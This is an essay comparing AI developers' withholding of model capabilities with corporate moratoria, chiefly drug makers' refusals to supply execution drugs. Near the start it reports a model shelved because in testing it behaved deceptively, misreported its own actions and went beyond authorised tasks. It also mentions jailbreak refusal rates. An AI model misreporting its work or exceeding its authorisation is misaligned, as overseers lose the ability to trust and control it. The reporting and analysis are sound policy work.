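# What corporate product moratoria teach about AI developers withholding capabilities

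## What withholding an AI capability means

AI developers sometimes build a system and then decline to supply it. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In the company's own tests, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. On 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and presented it as its most capable model for complex professional work, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

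Whether that counts as keeping to a refusal depends on what one thinks OpenAI had refused to do. The same ambiguity has arisen in other industries, where companies have declined to supply drugs, seeds, guns and face recognition software. These cases are some of the better evidence on how AI developers' refusals are likely to go, but using them requires some care with words.

A developer withholds an AI capability when it chooses not to train, use, release or permit some use of a capability that it has or could build. A capability is something a system can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in a web browser or, in the case of OpenAI's Voice Engine, copying a person's voice from a short recording. Withholding a capability is different from withholding a model, because a developer can release a model but withhold one of its capabilities, or withhold a model and then ship the same capabilities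 in the next one.

### What there is to hold back

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Software combines the weights with an input, such as a question, to compute an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. Computers repeatedly run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers of language models usually begin with pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text. Later they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for passing tests.

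Training compute is the total calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token of training text, a token being a word or a piece of one. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion tokens:

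6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) cited a reported cost of more than $10 million to train one large model and observed that very few organisations could train a model of that size. Today's frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, cost far more to train.

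Once a model's weights exist, copying them costs about as much as copying any other large file, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. The usual way to alter it is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts, but someone else might fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

A developer that wants to prevent this can keep the model's weights private and sell hosted access. The model then runs on machines the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can see those requests, block some of them and close accounts. It gives up all of these abilities if it releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

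A rival can reproduce a good part of a hosted model's skill without stealing its weights. It does this through distillation, which means asking the model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers.

### Six forms of withholding

The strongest form of withholding is not to train the model at all. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August. Developers have shown little interest in stopping training permanently. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the field to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

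A developer can also train a model but not use it, even inside the company. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal activities involving the model that did not meet new security controls, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This is only a partial example, because work that met the controls could continue. In a full example, the developer would finish a model and leave it unused, and outsiders could not easily find out that it existed.

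A developer can also use a model internally and share its results without releasing the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

The fourth form is release to vetted users only. When OpenAI announced in September that Astra was nearly ready, it reserved the most advanced cybersecurity work for what Fortune (2026) described as a handful of partners, with a wider group of defenders to follow. This arrangement, called tiered access, gives approved users a less restricted version of a model than the public gets. Anthropic had gone further with Claude Mythos Preview, which only a chosen consortium could use.

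Offering hosted access while keeping the weights back is a still weaker form of withholding, because in principle any paying customer can use the model. GPT-3 is the standard example. OpenAI offered it to researchers only through its own cloud service. When OpenAI first announced the previous model, GPT-2, it published only a much smaller version.

The last form of withholding is to release a model to the public but refuse some uses. OpenAI has trained Astra, which is publicly available, to decline certain cyber requests, and runs separate software to catch what the training misses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of jailbreak tests, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Training alone therefore failed to stop about one in twelve of these attempts.

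This order ranks the forms by how few people can use the capability, not by safety, and the two rankings differ at the third form. OpenAI's plan for Astra covered two routes to serious harm. A malicious person could misuse the model, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Refusing to release a model prevents much of the misuse, but it does nothing to prevent unauthorised actions, which are possible as soon as the developer runs the model with access to tools and networks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models were behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

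More than two dozen sources told Mills of debates at OpenAI and Anthropic about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use or to stop training new ones. Keeping the models internal could satisfy someone who mainly fears misuse by outsiders, but not someone who thinks the developers can no longer control their own models.

Several forms of withholding can also apply to one model at once. By early September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs, was preparing to give testers Astra's advanced cyber functions, and planned a public version with refusals built in, while keeping the weights to itself. Whether OpenAI "withheld Astra" therefore depends on which users and which functions are meant. News reports also blur these forms. When Anthropic put off its next round of training in November 2026, Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*,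 described a delay in pre-training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in general releases. A firm could keep either promise while breaking the other.

### Refusing to sell and restricting use

Four older cases provide the main comparisons.

- Since about 2011 a series of drug makers, Pfizer among them, have tried to keep their products out of lethal injections in American prisons.
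- In 1999 Monsanto, then the best-known developer of genetically modified crops, promised not to commercialise seeds engineered to grow into plants with sterile seed, which farmers could not have saved and replanted.
- In 2018 Dick's Sporting Goods, a large American retail chain, stopped selling assault-style rifles after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida.
- In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on their face recognition business that cut off the police.

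All four cases involved a moratorium, which is a company's declared refusal, indefinitely or for a set time, to sell a product or serve a class of buyer. A moratorium can be a refusal to sell, in which the firm supplies the product to nobody, or an end-use restriction, in which it keeps selling the product but bars a particular use or user. Monsanto's promise and Dick's decision to drop the rifles were both refusals to sell.

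The drug cases were mostly end-use restrictions. The drugs that prisons wanted were ordinary hospital medicines, and a company that withdrew them would have harmed patients. So in 2016 Pfizer kept selling the seven products concerned but required its distributors not to resell them to prisons for executions. At least one company, the American manufacturer Hospira, instead stopped making a drug altogether, the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, in 2011.

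Face recognition moratoria divide in a similar way between withdrawing a product and restricting who can use it, though accounts often miss this. Contractor and colleagues grouped IBM, Amazon and Microsoft together as no longer offering general-purpose face recognition to law enforcement. But IBM stopped offering it to anyone, while Amazon and Microsoft stopped offering it only to the police, Amazon at first for one year and Microsoft pending a national law from Congress.

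The distinction matters because it affects what the firm has to do afterwards. A retailer that stops stocking a rifle has little left to police, but a drug maker with an end-use restriction has to follow its product through wholesalers and buyers who may resell it or lie about how they will use it. Contractor and colleagues, who favour writing restrictions on use into AI licences, acknowledge that the licensor has to work out how it would detect a violation, what the consequences would be and how it could enforce them. Its remedy is a lawsuit or arbitration for breach of contract or infringement of intellectual property. That may deter a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but it seems unlikely to deter an anonymous fraudster who has downloaded the weights.

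End-use restrictions are already common in AI. Anthropic supplied its models to the American military but insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as Reason reported in *AI Companies Learn the Word No*. Tiered access and refusals trained into a public model are also end-use restrictions. An AI developer that hosts its model can inspect each request as it arrives, an advantage Pfizer lacked because it could not see what happened to a vial after delivery.

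However, a developer that can see a request may still not know its purpose, because a security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question about the same flaw. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also block some legitimate defensive work, as Axios noted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Drug makers could tell uses apart more easily, because prisons and hospitals are separate customers.

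The drug and face recognition cases are therefore relevant mainly to the weaker forms of withholding, in which a developer sells a model but tries to control who uses it and for what. They are much less relevant to a decision not to train a model. Monsanto's promise is closer to that decision, since the company gave up a product before it reached the market.

### Keeping one's word and keeping the capability away

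A moratorium can "work" in two senses. The firm can do what it announced for as long as it said it would, or users can be kept from getting the capability from any source. The firm has a good deal of control over the first outcome, but the second also depends on rivals, thieves, resellers and customers.

OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and it did not. On the public record it kept its word, but the wording leaves unclear whether it cancelled the model or only postponed it. A company that has only postponed a model can release it later without breaking a promise. Bloomberg wrote of a "scrapped" update, whereas Exame, in *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), reported that OpenAI, in its own document of 18 November, described postponing the model to allow more time to meet its safety criteria.

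Users did not wait long for the capability. A useful measure is the delay gained, which is the time between when the withholding firm could have supplied a capability and when a user gets it from any source. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have been ready in October, GPT-6.2 Astra can do at least as much, and no rival offered the same capability sooner, the delay gained was between 17 and 47 days. If a rival did offer it sooner, the delay was shorter.

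A short delay is not necessarily a failure. OpenAI objected to GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior, not to customers having a model that could do the work. If the successor stays within its instructions, seven weeks was long enough.

The restriction on Astra's hacking skills is instead meant to keep them from attackers. OpenAI could follow its policy fully and still fail if a competitor released an equally capable model or someone found a jailbreak.

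A developer could also break its promise without giving customers any new capability. If it had promised to stop training, it could quietly resume and keep the resulting model to itself. Outsiders probably wouldn't notice, because checking a promise not to train requires access to the developer's computing records and staff, whereas they can check whether a capability has spread by looking at what is on sale.

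## When one firm's refusal keeps a capability out of reach

Working out the delay gained takes two dates, and the first of them depends on the user:

delay gained = earliest date on which the user can get the capability from any other source − date on which the firm could have supplied it

"Any other source" covers rivals, resellers, open-weight models, thieves and leaks from the withholding firm itself. If a rival was already selling the capability before the firm was ready to release it, withholding it causes no delay.

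In an invented example, a developer finishes a model in April that can find serious flaws in software, and decides not to release it. In June a rival starts selling hosted access to an equally capable model, which refuses requests that look like attacks. In October a third company publishes the weights of another equally capable model, and anyone who downloads them can remove the refusals.

A software company that wants to check its own code can use the rival's model, so its delay is two months. A criminal who needs an unguarded copy has to wait six months for the open weights. Suppose thieves take the first developer's weights in May and post them online. For anyone willing to use a stolen copy, both delays fall to one month after April. The developer has kept its word and its rivals have been no faster, but the delay is shorter because it depends only on the earliest source a user can turn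 to.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this mathematically by giving each route to a substitute a constant chance of opening at any time. Because the chances of independent routes add up, three routes that would each take three years on average produce a first substitute after an average of one year. A firm that closes one of them altogether lengthens that average wait to only a year and a half.

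The waits also differ between users, and defenders sometimes wait longer than attackers. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal weights or buy access through a middleman, while a small hospital can do neither. In Commey's model, restriction gives sophisticated attackers better access than defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. That doesn't make release the better policy, because casual attackers have few other ways to get the capability and would gain the most from its release.

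For the same reason, the date that matters is when a user can run the model, which may be well after its publication. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, eleven days after offering hosted access. It recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run the model, so most people who can download the weights cannot use them.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

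If a refusal delays a capability only briefly, critics can say it was pointless. The best-known treatment of this replaceability argument is a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, republished in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). In one of his cases, a scientist thinks his country should not research chemical weapons, but takes a job doing so because another scientist would otherwise take it. Another case is the defence of British arms sales to South Africa under apartheid. Glover noticed that the argument could excuse almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since someone else can always be found to do it. He also thought it was very hard to refute for people who, like him, judge acts by their consequences.

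Applied to a company, the argument needs four premises:

1. If we do not supply this capability, someone else will.
2. Their version will arrive as soon, work as well and cost as little as ours.
3. Our refusal will have no other effects that matter.
4. Supplying something is not wrong if it leaves nobody worse off.

One argument holds that if another firm would supply the capability anyway, and consequences decide what is right, the company does nothing wrong by supplying it and may as well take the money. Glover largely granted both premises and concentrated on the other effects of refusing. Later writers have challenged the premises.

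*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which addresses mathematicians facing requests for harmful work, proposes replacing "will" with "might" in the argument that someone else will do the work if they refuse, because a substitute may be hard to find, slow to bring in or less skilled. "Will" is safest where able people are already queuing for the job. MacAskill (2013) has that setting in mind when he defends this kind of reasoning in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, he counts the doctor's contribution as one life a week. He treats harmful jobs the same way. An engineer who joins a petrochemical company makes climate change worse only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than it would have with her replacement.

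An AI developer's most defensible argument against withholding a capability is that a more reckless company would take its place. If so, a careful company might reduce the total harm by developing the capability. Anthropic has argued that one company pausing alone can make the world less safe.

But a job vacancy is a poor model of a product market. A company with one vacancy hires only one engineer, whereas a second AI developer can launch a model without the first withdrawing its own. The careful company's product may therefore add to the supply instead of replacing a competitor's. Christensen notes in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that an extra arms seller can lower prices, letting a brutal government afford more weapons.

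Timing also matters because the first developer to reach a capability is its only source until another catches up. During those months, "someone else will" is a prediction, since no substitute exists yet.

### Later, worse or dearer

In 2014, Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called its origin "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought the gas from the United States. Christensen responds that the existence of other willing sellers does very little to show that a sale makes no difference. One would have to know how much they were offering, when, at what price, and whether their own governments might block the sale. Buyers usually have some reason for choosing one supplier over another, so he would presume that a sale makes a difference until the seller shows otherwise.

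American export law contains a more careful version of Hammond's point. Under the "foreign availability" rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, a substitute defeats an export control only if it is actually available, comes from outside the United States, is of comparable quality, and exists in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. For countries subject to these controls, BIS, the Commerce Department's export office, considers a control ineffective when keeping it would not restrict the supply of items that add significantly to the country's military strength.

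These are good questions to put to an AI developer that says its restraint is useless. An open-weight model can most easily match a withheld model in quantity, since copies cost almost nothing. Matching its quality, and doing so by the same date, is harder. Commey cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The tests covered hacking skills, and some of the evidence came from only a handful of simulated networks, so the gap may be different elsewhere. Still, several months is a real delay, and the six months in the invented example is plausible.

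Developers have written something like the replaceability argument into their policies. GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that the companies consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors already offer. A company might therefore weaken its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI objects that a company can't easily measure a rival's model or be sure that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Even when the company has judged its rival correctly, a second poorly guarded model can increase the risk, because accidents such as bad medical advice are likely to increase with the number of users.

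A company might reply that its own share of such damage is too small to count. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, summarises Glover's answer to this. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each eating a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager could notice what any single bandit took, but the villagers are left with no lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

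### What else a refusal changes

Glover replies to the chemical weapons scientist that refusing has side effects. It frees him to do more useful research, may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and lets him campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.

Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, and more people sell. A company's refusal could start a spiral among its competitors, and so could its decision to give in. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all limited their face recognition business in the same month, which is consistent with an upward spiral, although the same public pressure could have moved all three. GovAI's worry that matching a rival's safeguards will erode standards describes a downward spiral. Glover admits that nobody can predict where a spiral will begin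 or how fast it will move, so the possibility of one is a real reason to refuse but is hard to weigh.

He also concedes that the side effects of refusing a job don't always outweigh the reasons to take it. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offer may influence nobody by refusing. Bertrand Russell's refusal would have had more influence because people paid attention to what he did. A leading AI developer seems much closer to Russell's position.

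### Using a short delay

A delay of a few months can be valuable to people who use it, even if a substitute is certain to arrive. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between a software defender and an attacker after an AI developer has decided how to release a new model. The defender has to find a flaw, write and test a patch, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit.

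Because the attacker's path is shorter, giving both sides the new model at the same time does not help the defender and can leave it worse off. Withholding the model from both gives the defender no head start either. The defender gains when it gets the model first. Mozilla had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before any public release of the model. The general result is less certain than this example because Landolt and colleagues relied on a panel of language models to estimate what AI adds to each side.

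They also leave out the possibility that the attacker finds a substitute during the head start. Commey includes it. Let μ be the rate per year at which defenders get protection in place, λ the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years. The chance that the defenders finish before the attackers have a substitute and before the public release is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

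In Commey's illustrative example, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers take a little over a year (λ = 0.95). A two-month head start then succeeds about 32% of the time and a six-month one about 60%. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it hardly helps. Nobody has measured these rates for a real model, so the numbers only illustrate how the chance of success depends on speed. Still, they suggest that a developer claiming to give defenders time should be able to say who is using that time and how quickly.

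### Refusing even if it changes nothing

The remaining premise is that a harmless sale cannot be wrong. Glover discussed a rival view that he named after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover was unpersuaded, because he thought that people who refuse to take part in a wrong may leave others to suffer for it, and that we tend to confuse admiring someone's character with agreeing with what they did.

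Christensen describes a case from the philosopher Victor Tadros that supports the opposite conclusion. A soldier is about to kill a villager and offers a passing traveller some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager will die either way, but it seems plainly wrong for the traveller to accept. A company that profits from selling what others would have sold is in a somewhat similar position, though Christensen points out that the traveller intends the harm, while an arms exporter may only foresee it.

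His own objection relies on consequences. People who learn that a foreign firm has armed their oppressors may reasonably conclude that the firm does not care about them. He calls this insult an expressed harm and counts it in addition to any harm the weapons do. It probably matters more for face recognition sold to a police force, where the people affected can find out who supplied it, than for a hacking tool whose origin nobody traces.

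Neither of these reasons helps a firm that claims to be protecting the public, because that claim depends on the capability staying out of reach.

### Six conditions for a lasting delay

One firm's refusal can delay access to a capability, but the delay could end in several ways. A user might find another supplier, wait for a rival to offer the product, obtain a copy, or get it from the firm under a pretext. The firm might give up its refusal, or a government might overrule it. The capability stays out of reach only if none of these happens.

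1. Supply is scarce. The product, or something needed to make it, passes through a chokepoint, a stage of supply that so few parties control that one refusal stops or greatly slows the flow. Execution drugs are the main historical example.
2. Rivals are slow. No fast follower, meaning a competitor that reaches the same capability soon after the leader, is ready to sell it.
3. Copying is costly. Outsiders cannot cheaply steal the product, reproduce it from the original or pass it on.
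4. The use can be separated from the product. The firm can block the harmful use while still serving everyone else, and buyers cannot easily disguise what they want it for.
5. The cost is bearable. The firm can go without the revenue, and put up with angry customers and investors, for as long as the refusal has to last.
6. The government does not undo the refusal. It neither forces the firm to supply nor helps the user get the capability elsewhere.

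Not every refusal needs all six conditions. A firm that stops selling a product to everybody does not need to tell one use from another, though it gives up more revenue. Scarce supply can also slow rivals that depend on the same input. But meeting one condition well often cannot make up for failing another. A single theft can make it irrelevant that rivals are slow, as it did in the invented example.

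The conditions also have to hold only as long as the refusal needs to work. A rival seven months behind is tolerable for a developer that wants to give defenders six months to patch their software, but not for one that wants to keep a capability from attackers permanently.

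## How drug makers' control of supply affected executions

Execution drugs are the best test of the first condition, scarce supply. At the start of 2011, 34 of the 35 states that executed prisoners by lethal injection used the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, and Hospira was its only American manufacturer, according to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011). States usually followed it with two other drugs, one to paralyse the prisoner and one to stop the heart. The companies that later refused to supply prisons wanted a permanent result, so a delay of a few months would have helped them little.

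### From Hospira to Pfizer

The Pentothal shortage began before anyone refused to sell the drug. Hospira's stocks ran low in 2009 because its raw-material suppliers had manufacturing problems, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Hospira kills production of death-row drug, Pentothal* (2011). The company planned to restart production in early 2011 at its plant in Liscate, Italy, but Italian officials would allow this only if none of the drug was used in executions. They wanted Hospira to control it "all the way to the ultimate end user", according to a company press release quoted in DrBicuspid's *Politics prompt permanent end to U.S. Pentothal production* (2011).

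After talking to its wholesalers, Hospira decided that it could not promise to keep the drug out of executions. It discontinued the drug on 21 January 2011. The company said the Italian plant was the only viable place to make it, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. company discontinues key death penalty drug* (2011).

Hospira said it had never condoned the use of thiopental in executions, but it had been ready to keep selling the drug. It left the market because a foreign government set a condition it could not meet, so its exit is weak evidence of how long a company will stand by its own principles. Fierce Pharma's *Thiopental shortage to linger with Hospira's exit* noted that many doctors had switched to other anaesthetics during the shortage, which probably made the decision easier. Manufacturing Chemist's *Hospira to pull out of sodium thiopental market*, however, found some anaesthetists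 worried about losing the drug.

States had already started looking for other drugs and suppliers. Oklahoma had carried out an execution in December 2010 with pentobarbital, a sedative that vets use to put animals down, so Hospira's exit did not delay executions there. Arizona had bought thiopental abroad, and Nebraska had found a supplier in India.

By July 2011 almost every state with the death penalty was using pentobarbital or planned to, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Pharmaceutical Company Restricts Access to Drug Used in U.S. Executions*. The Center is a non-profit research group that takes no position on the death penalty but criticises how states apply it. The states, which had depended on Hospira, now depended on Lundbeck, the Danish company that made pentobarbital.

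Lundbeck quickly came under pressure. In April 2011, Britain banned exports of pentobarbital and two other execution drugs to the United States (Gabbatt and Batty, 2011, *Danish firm Lundbeck to stop US jails using drug for lethal injections*). In June, more than 60 doctors published in *The Lancet* an open letter to Lundbeck's chief executive. On 1 July, the company announced that it would screen orders and make buyers promise not to resell. The European Union later imposed its own export controls, which are part of the reason drug companies refuse to sell to prisons, according to *US adding firing squads, electrocution and gassing to federal execution methods* (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026).

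In December 2011 Lundbeck sold the manufacturing rights to Akorn, an American company. Akorn kept the restriction, though restrictions can easily lapse when a product changes hands. Other companies followed. The Center's *Lethal Injection*, a dated list of public statements, includes about twenty drug makers that objected to executions or restricted sales between 2010 and 2023.

Pfizer, which had bought Hospira in 2015, joined them on 13 May 2016 by restricting seven products, including midazolam (a sedative), pancuronium bromide (a paralytic) and potassium chloride (which can stop the heart). The restrictions cut off the last major American source of the drugs that states used in combination, according to Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States*.

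### How the contracts worked

A drug maker normally sells to wholesalers, who sell to hospitals, pharmacies and other buyers. Lundbeck had never sold pentobarbital directly to a prison. Its chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, explained in the Associated Press story *Danes restrict use of death penalty drug* that prisons had bought the drug through stores and wholesalers.

Lundbeck moved all supply of pentobarbital to a specialty pharmacy "drop ship" programme, in which the product goes straight to the customer who ordered it, without passing through a wholesaler's general stock. Nessuno tocchi Caino's *Lundbeck overhauls pentobarbital distribution program to restrict misuse* (2011) describes the programme using the company's press release. Hospitals had to agree in writing not to pass the drug on. Lundbeck reviewed each order before shipment and turned down orders from prisons in states that were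 carrying out executions.

Drug makers already shipped about 9% of their products this way for other reasons, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. These were typically expensive cancer treatments, drugs that are hard to make and drugs in low demand. Reviewing every order would be much harder for a medicine that hospitals buy in bulk every week.

The agreement could still fail if a hospital or pharmacy signed it and then resold the drug, and Wiinberg acknowledged that Lundbeck could not guarantee the outcome. But Dan Steiber, who edited a trade magazine for specialty pharmacists, pointed out that the agreement would let Lundbeck prove it had done everything it could. That proof protects a company even if prisons still obtain the drug.

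A distributor that broke Pfizer's policy could face a claim for breach of contract and lose the right to sell any Pfizer medicine, according to Robert Dunham, who then ran the Death Penalty Information Center. Few distributors would risk that for a prison's order of a few vials. But the threat works only if the business needs Pfizer's other products and Pfizer finds out about the sale.

### How states got round the refusals

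Reprieve, a British legal charity that had pressed drug makers to adopt these controls, treated Pfizer's announcement as a milestone. Maya Foa, who led its work on execution drugs, said that every manufacturer with federal approval for a potential execution drug had now blocked sales for that purpose, and that states would have to go underground to get one. Her claim about manufacturers was roughly right, though some drugs still got past the controls. In November 2017, Athenex publicly objected to executions after Arkansas had obtained the company's midazolam.

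States found it fairly easy to get execution drugs covertly. They turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order, such as a liquid version of a tablet for a child who cannot swallow it. These pharmacies can prepare a copy of pentobarbital without buying any from its manufacturer. In March 2015, two professional bodies for pharmacists, one of them specifically for compounders, discouraged their members from supplying executions, but a state needs only one willing pharmacy.

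The quality of drugs from compounding pharmacies is doubtful. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Justice Department Finds Federal Execution Protocol May Cause "Unnecessary Pain and Suffering"* describes a federal review of 88 registered compounding pharmacies. For all but two, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had either never carried out an inspection or had found significant problems.

Many of the states that relied on compounders passed laws to keep the pharmacies' names secret, which they called a security precaution. Dale Baich, a lawyer for death row prisoners, said the purpose was to keep companies from learning that their products were being misused. Whatever the motive, secrecy undermines a distribution contract because it prevents the drug maker from identifying and punishing a distributor that breaks it.

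Buying abroad was less successful. In 2015 the FDA impounded sodium thiopental that Texas and Arizona had ordered from India, saying that importing the drug was banned and that the drug had no legal use in the United States. The federal agency was enforcing drug law rather than opposing executions, but its action made the drug makers' refusals somewhat more effective.

Other states switched drugs, often to midazolam. In 2014, Ohio, Oklahoma and Arizona all botched executions with it, according to Daily Press' *Justice Dept aims to ramp up executions* (2026). The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld Oklahoma's use of midazolam in 2015, by five votes to four.

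The refusals may have made it harder for prisoners to challenge a worse drug. The Center's *Methods of Execution* explains that since 2008 the Court has required a prisoner who objects to a method of execution to name an alternative that is feasible, ready to use and significantly less likely to cause severe pain. A state that could not buy thiopental or pentobarbital could answer that neither was available.

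Some states stopped relying on drugs. In 2024 Alabama became the first to execute a prisoner with nitrogen, which suffocates the prisoner by displacing oxygen. Louisiana adopted the same method and in March 2025 ended a 15-year pause in executions, according to the Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025). South Carolina executed three people by firing squad in 2025, according to Amnesty figures cited in Davis Vanguard's *Global Executions Surge to 44-Year High, Amnesty International Warns*. Idaho made the firing squad its main method from July 2026.

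These methods also have legal problems. In June 2026 a federal judge barred Alabama from using its nitrogen protocol on Jeffery Lee because she found it unconstitutionally cruel. The governor then set a new date to execute Lee by lethal injection, which suggests that Alabama had the drugs or expected to get them.

The federal government replaced its three-drug procedure with pentobarbital alone in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. It executed 13 people in the last few months of Donald Trump's first term, according to The Star's *US should use firing squads, electrocution as execution methods, Justice Department says* (2026).

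In April 2026 the Justice Department also directed the Bureau of Prisons to add the firing squad and other execution methods. The Center's *Department of Justice Releases Memo Calling for Expansion of Federal Death Penalty* (2026) reports that one reason the department gave was that activists had "waged a public campaign against providers of lethal injection drugs". The department thus cited the campaign's success as a reason to stop depending on those providers.

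### Executions since 2010

The yearly totals below, except for 2026, come from the Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026). WPXI's *Man set to be put to death for a police officer's killing* (2026) reported 39 executions nationally that year before Florida executed Ricardo Gonzalez on 1 December, and WLRN's *Florida executes the 40th person on death row* (2026) confirms his execution.

| Year | Executions | Methods other than lethal injection |
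|---|---:|---|
| 2010 | 46 | 1 electrocution, 1 firing squad |
| 2011 | 43 | none |
| 2012 | 43 | none |
| 2013 | 39 | 1 electrocution |
| 2014 | 35 | none |
| 2015 | 28 | none |
| 2016 | 20 | none |
| 2017 | 23 | none |
| 2018 | 25 | 2 electrocutions |
| 2019 | 22 | 2 electrocutions |
| 2020 | 17 | 1 electrocution |
| 2021 | 11 | none |
| 2022 | 18 | none |
| 2023 | 24 | none |
| 2024 | 25 | 3 nitrogen |
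| 2025 | 47 | 5 nitrogen, 3 firing squad |
| 2026, to 1 December | 40 | none in the Center's November count |

Executions fell from 98 in 1999 to 46 in 2010, before Hospira left the market, and then to 20 in 2016. They fell by four or five a year on average in both periods, but the percentage decline was about twice as fast in the later period, roughly 13% a year compared with 7%. The drug shortages may have had an effect, but these figures do not establish that they did.

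Other causes clearly contributed to the decline in executions. Courts imposed 325 new death sentences at the 1986 peak and only 23 in 2025. Blick's *31 peines capitales exécutées aux USA jusqu'ici en 2026* (2026), which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says death rows have shrunk by 44% since 2000, partly because defendants have had better lawyers. When Pfizer made its announcement in 2016, legal battles had also stopped executions in Florida and Oklahoma, two of the states that had used the death penalty most.

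Texas is a useful comparison because it uses only pentobarbital, which Pfizer did not make. State officials said in 2016 that they did not expect Pfizer's decision to affect them, and Texas was still using the drug in November 2026, as Miller and Mesa (2026) reported in *Map of States With Most Executions*. Yet executions in Texas also slowed, from 537 between 1976 and May 2016, or about 13 a year, to 63 in the next ten years, or about six a year. Whatever slowed executions in Texas probably slowed them in other states as well.

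The strongest evidence that drug makers slowed executions comes from Ohio. In 2015 the state postponed all executions until at least 2017, citing trouble obtaining drugs. It had executed 53 people by 2016 and only 56 by May 2026. Ohio now has a moratorium on executions, so the drug makers may not account for the whole slowdown, but they largely caused the first delay. Louisiana's long pause also suggests that they had an effect, since the state was struggling to find drugs in 2016 and resumed executions only after adopting nitrogen.

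Pfizer's restriction had no visible effect on the number of executions nationwide, which rose slightly in each of the next two years. It caused problems for states that still used a combination of drugs, but by then several of the states that executed the most people had switched to pentobarbital alone.

The 47 executions in 2025 were the most since 2009, and more than in the last year before Hospira left. The Center's *The Death Penalty in 2025* (2025) attributes the rise almost entirely to Florida. Governor Ron DeSantis oversaw 48 executions between 2019 and 19 November 2026, according to El Cronista's *US reaches 39 executions in 2026 after two carried out Thursday* (2026). Only nine were in his first six years.

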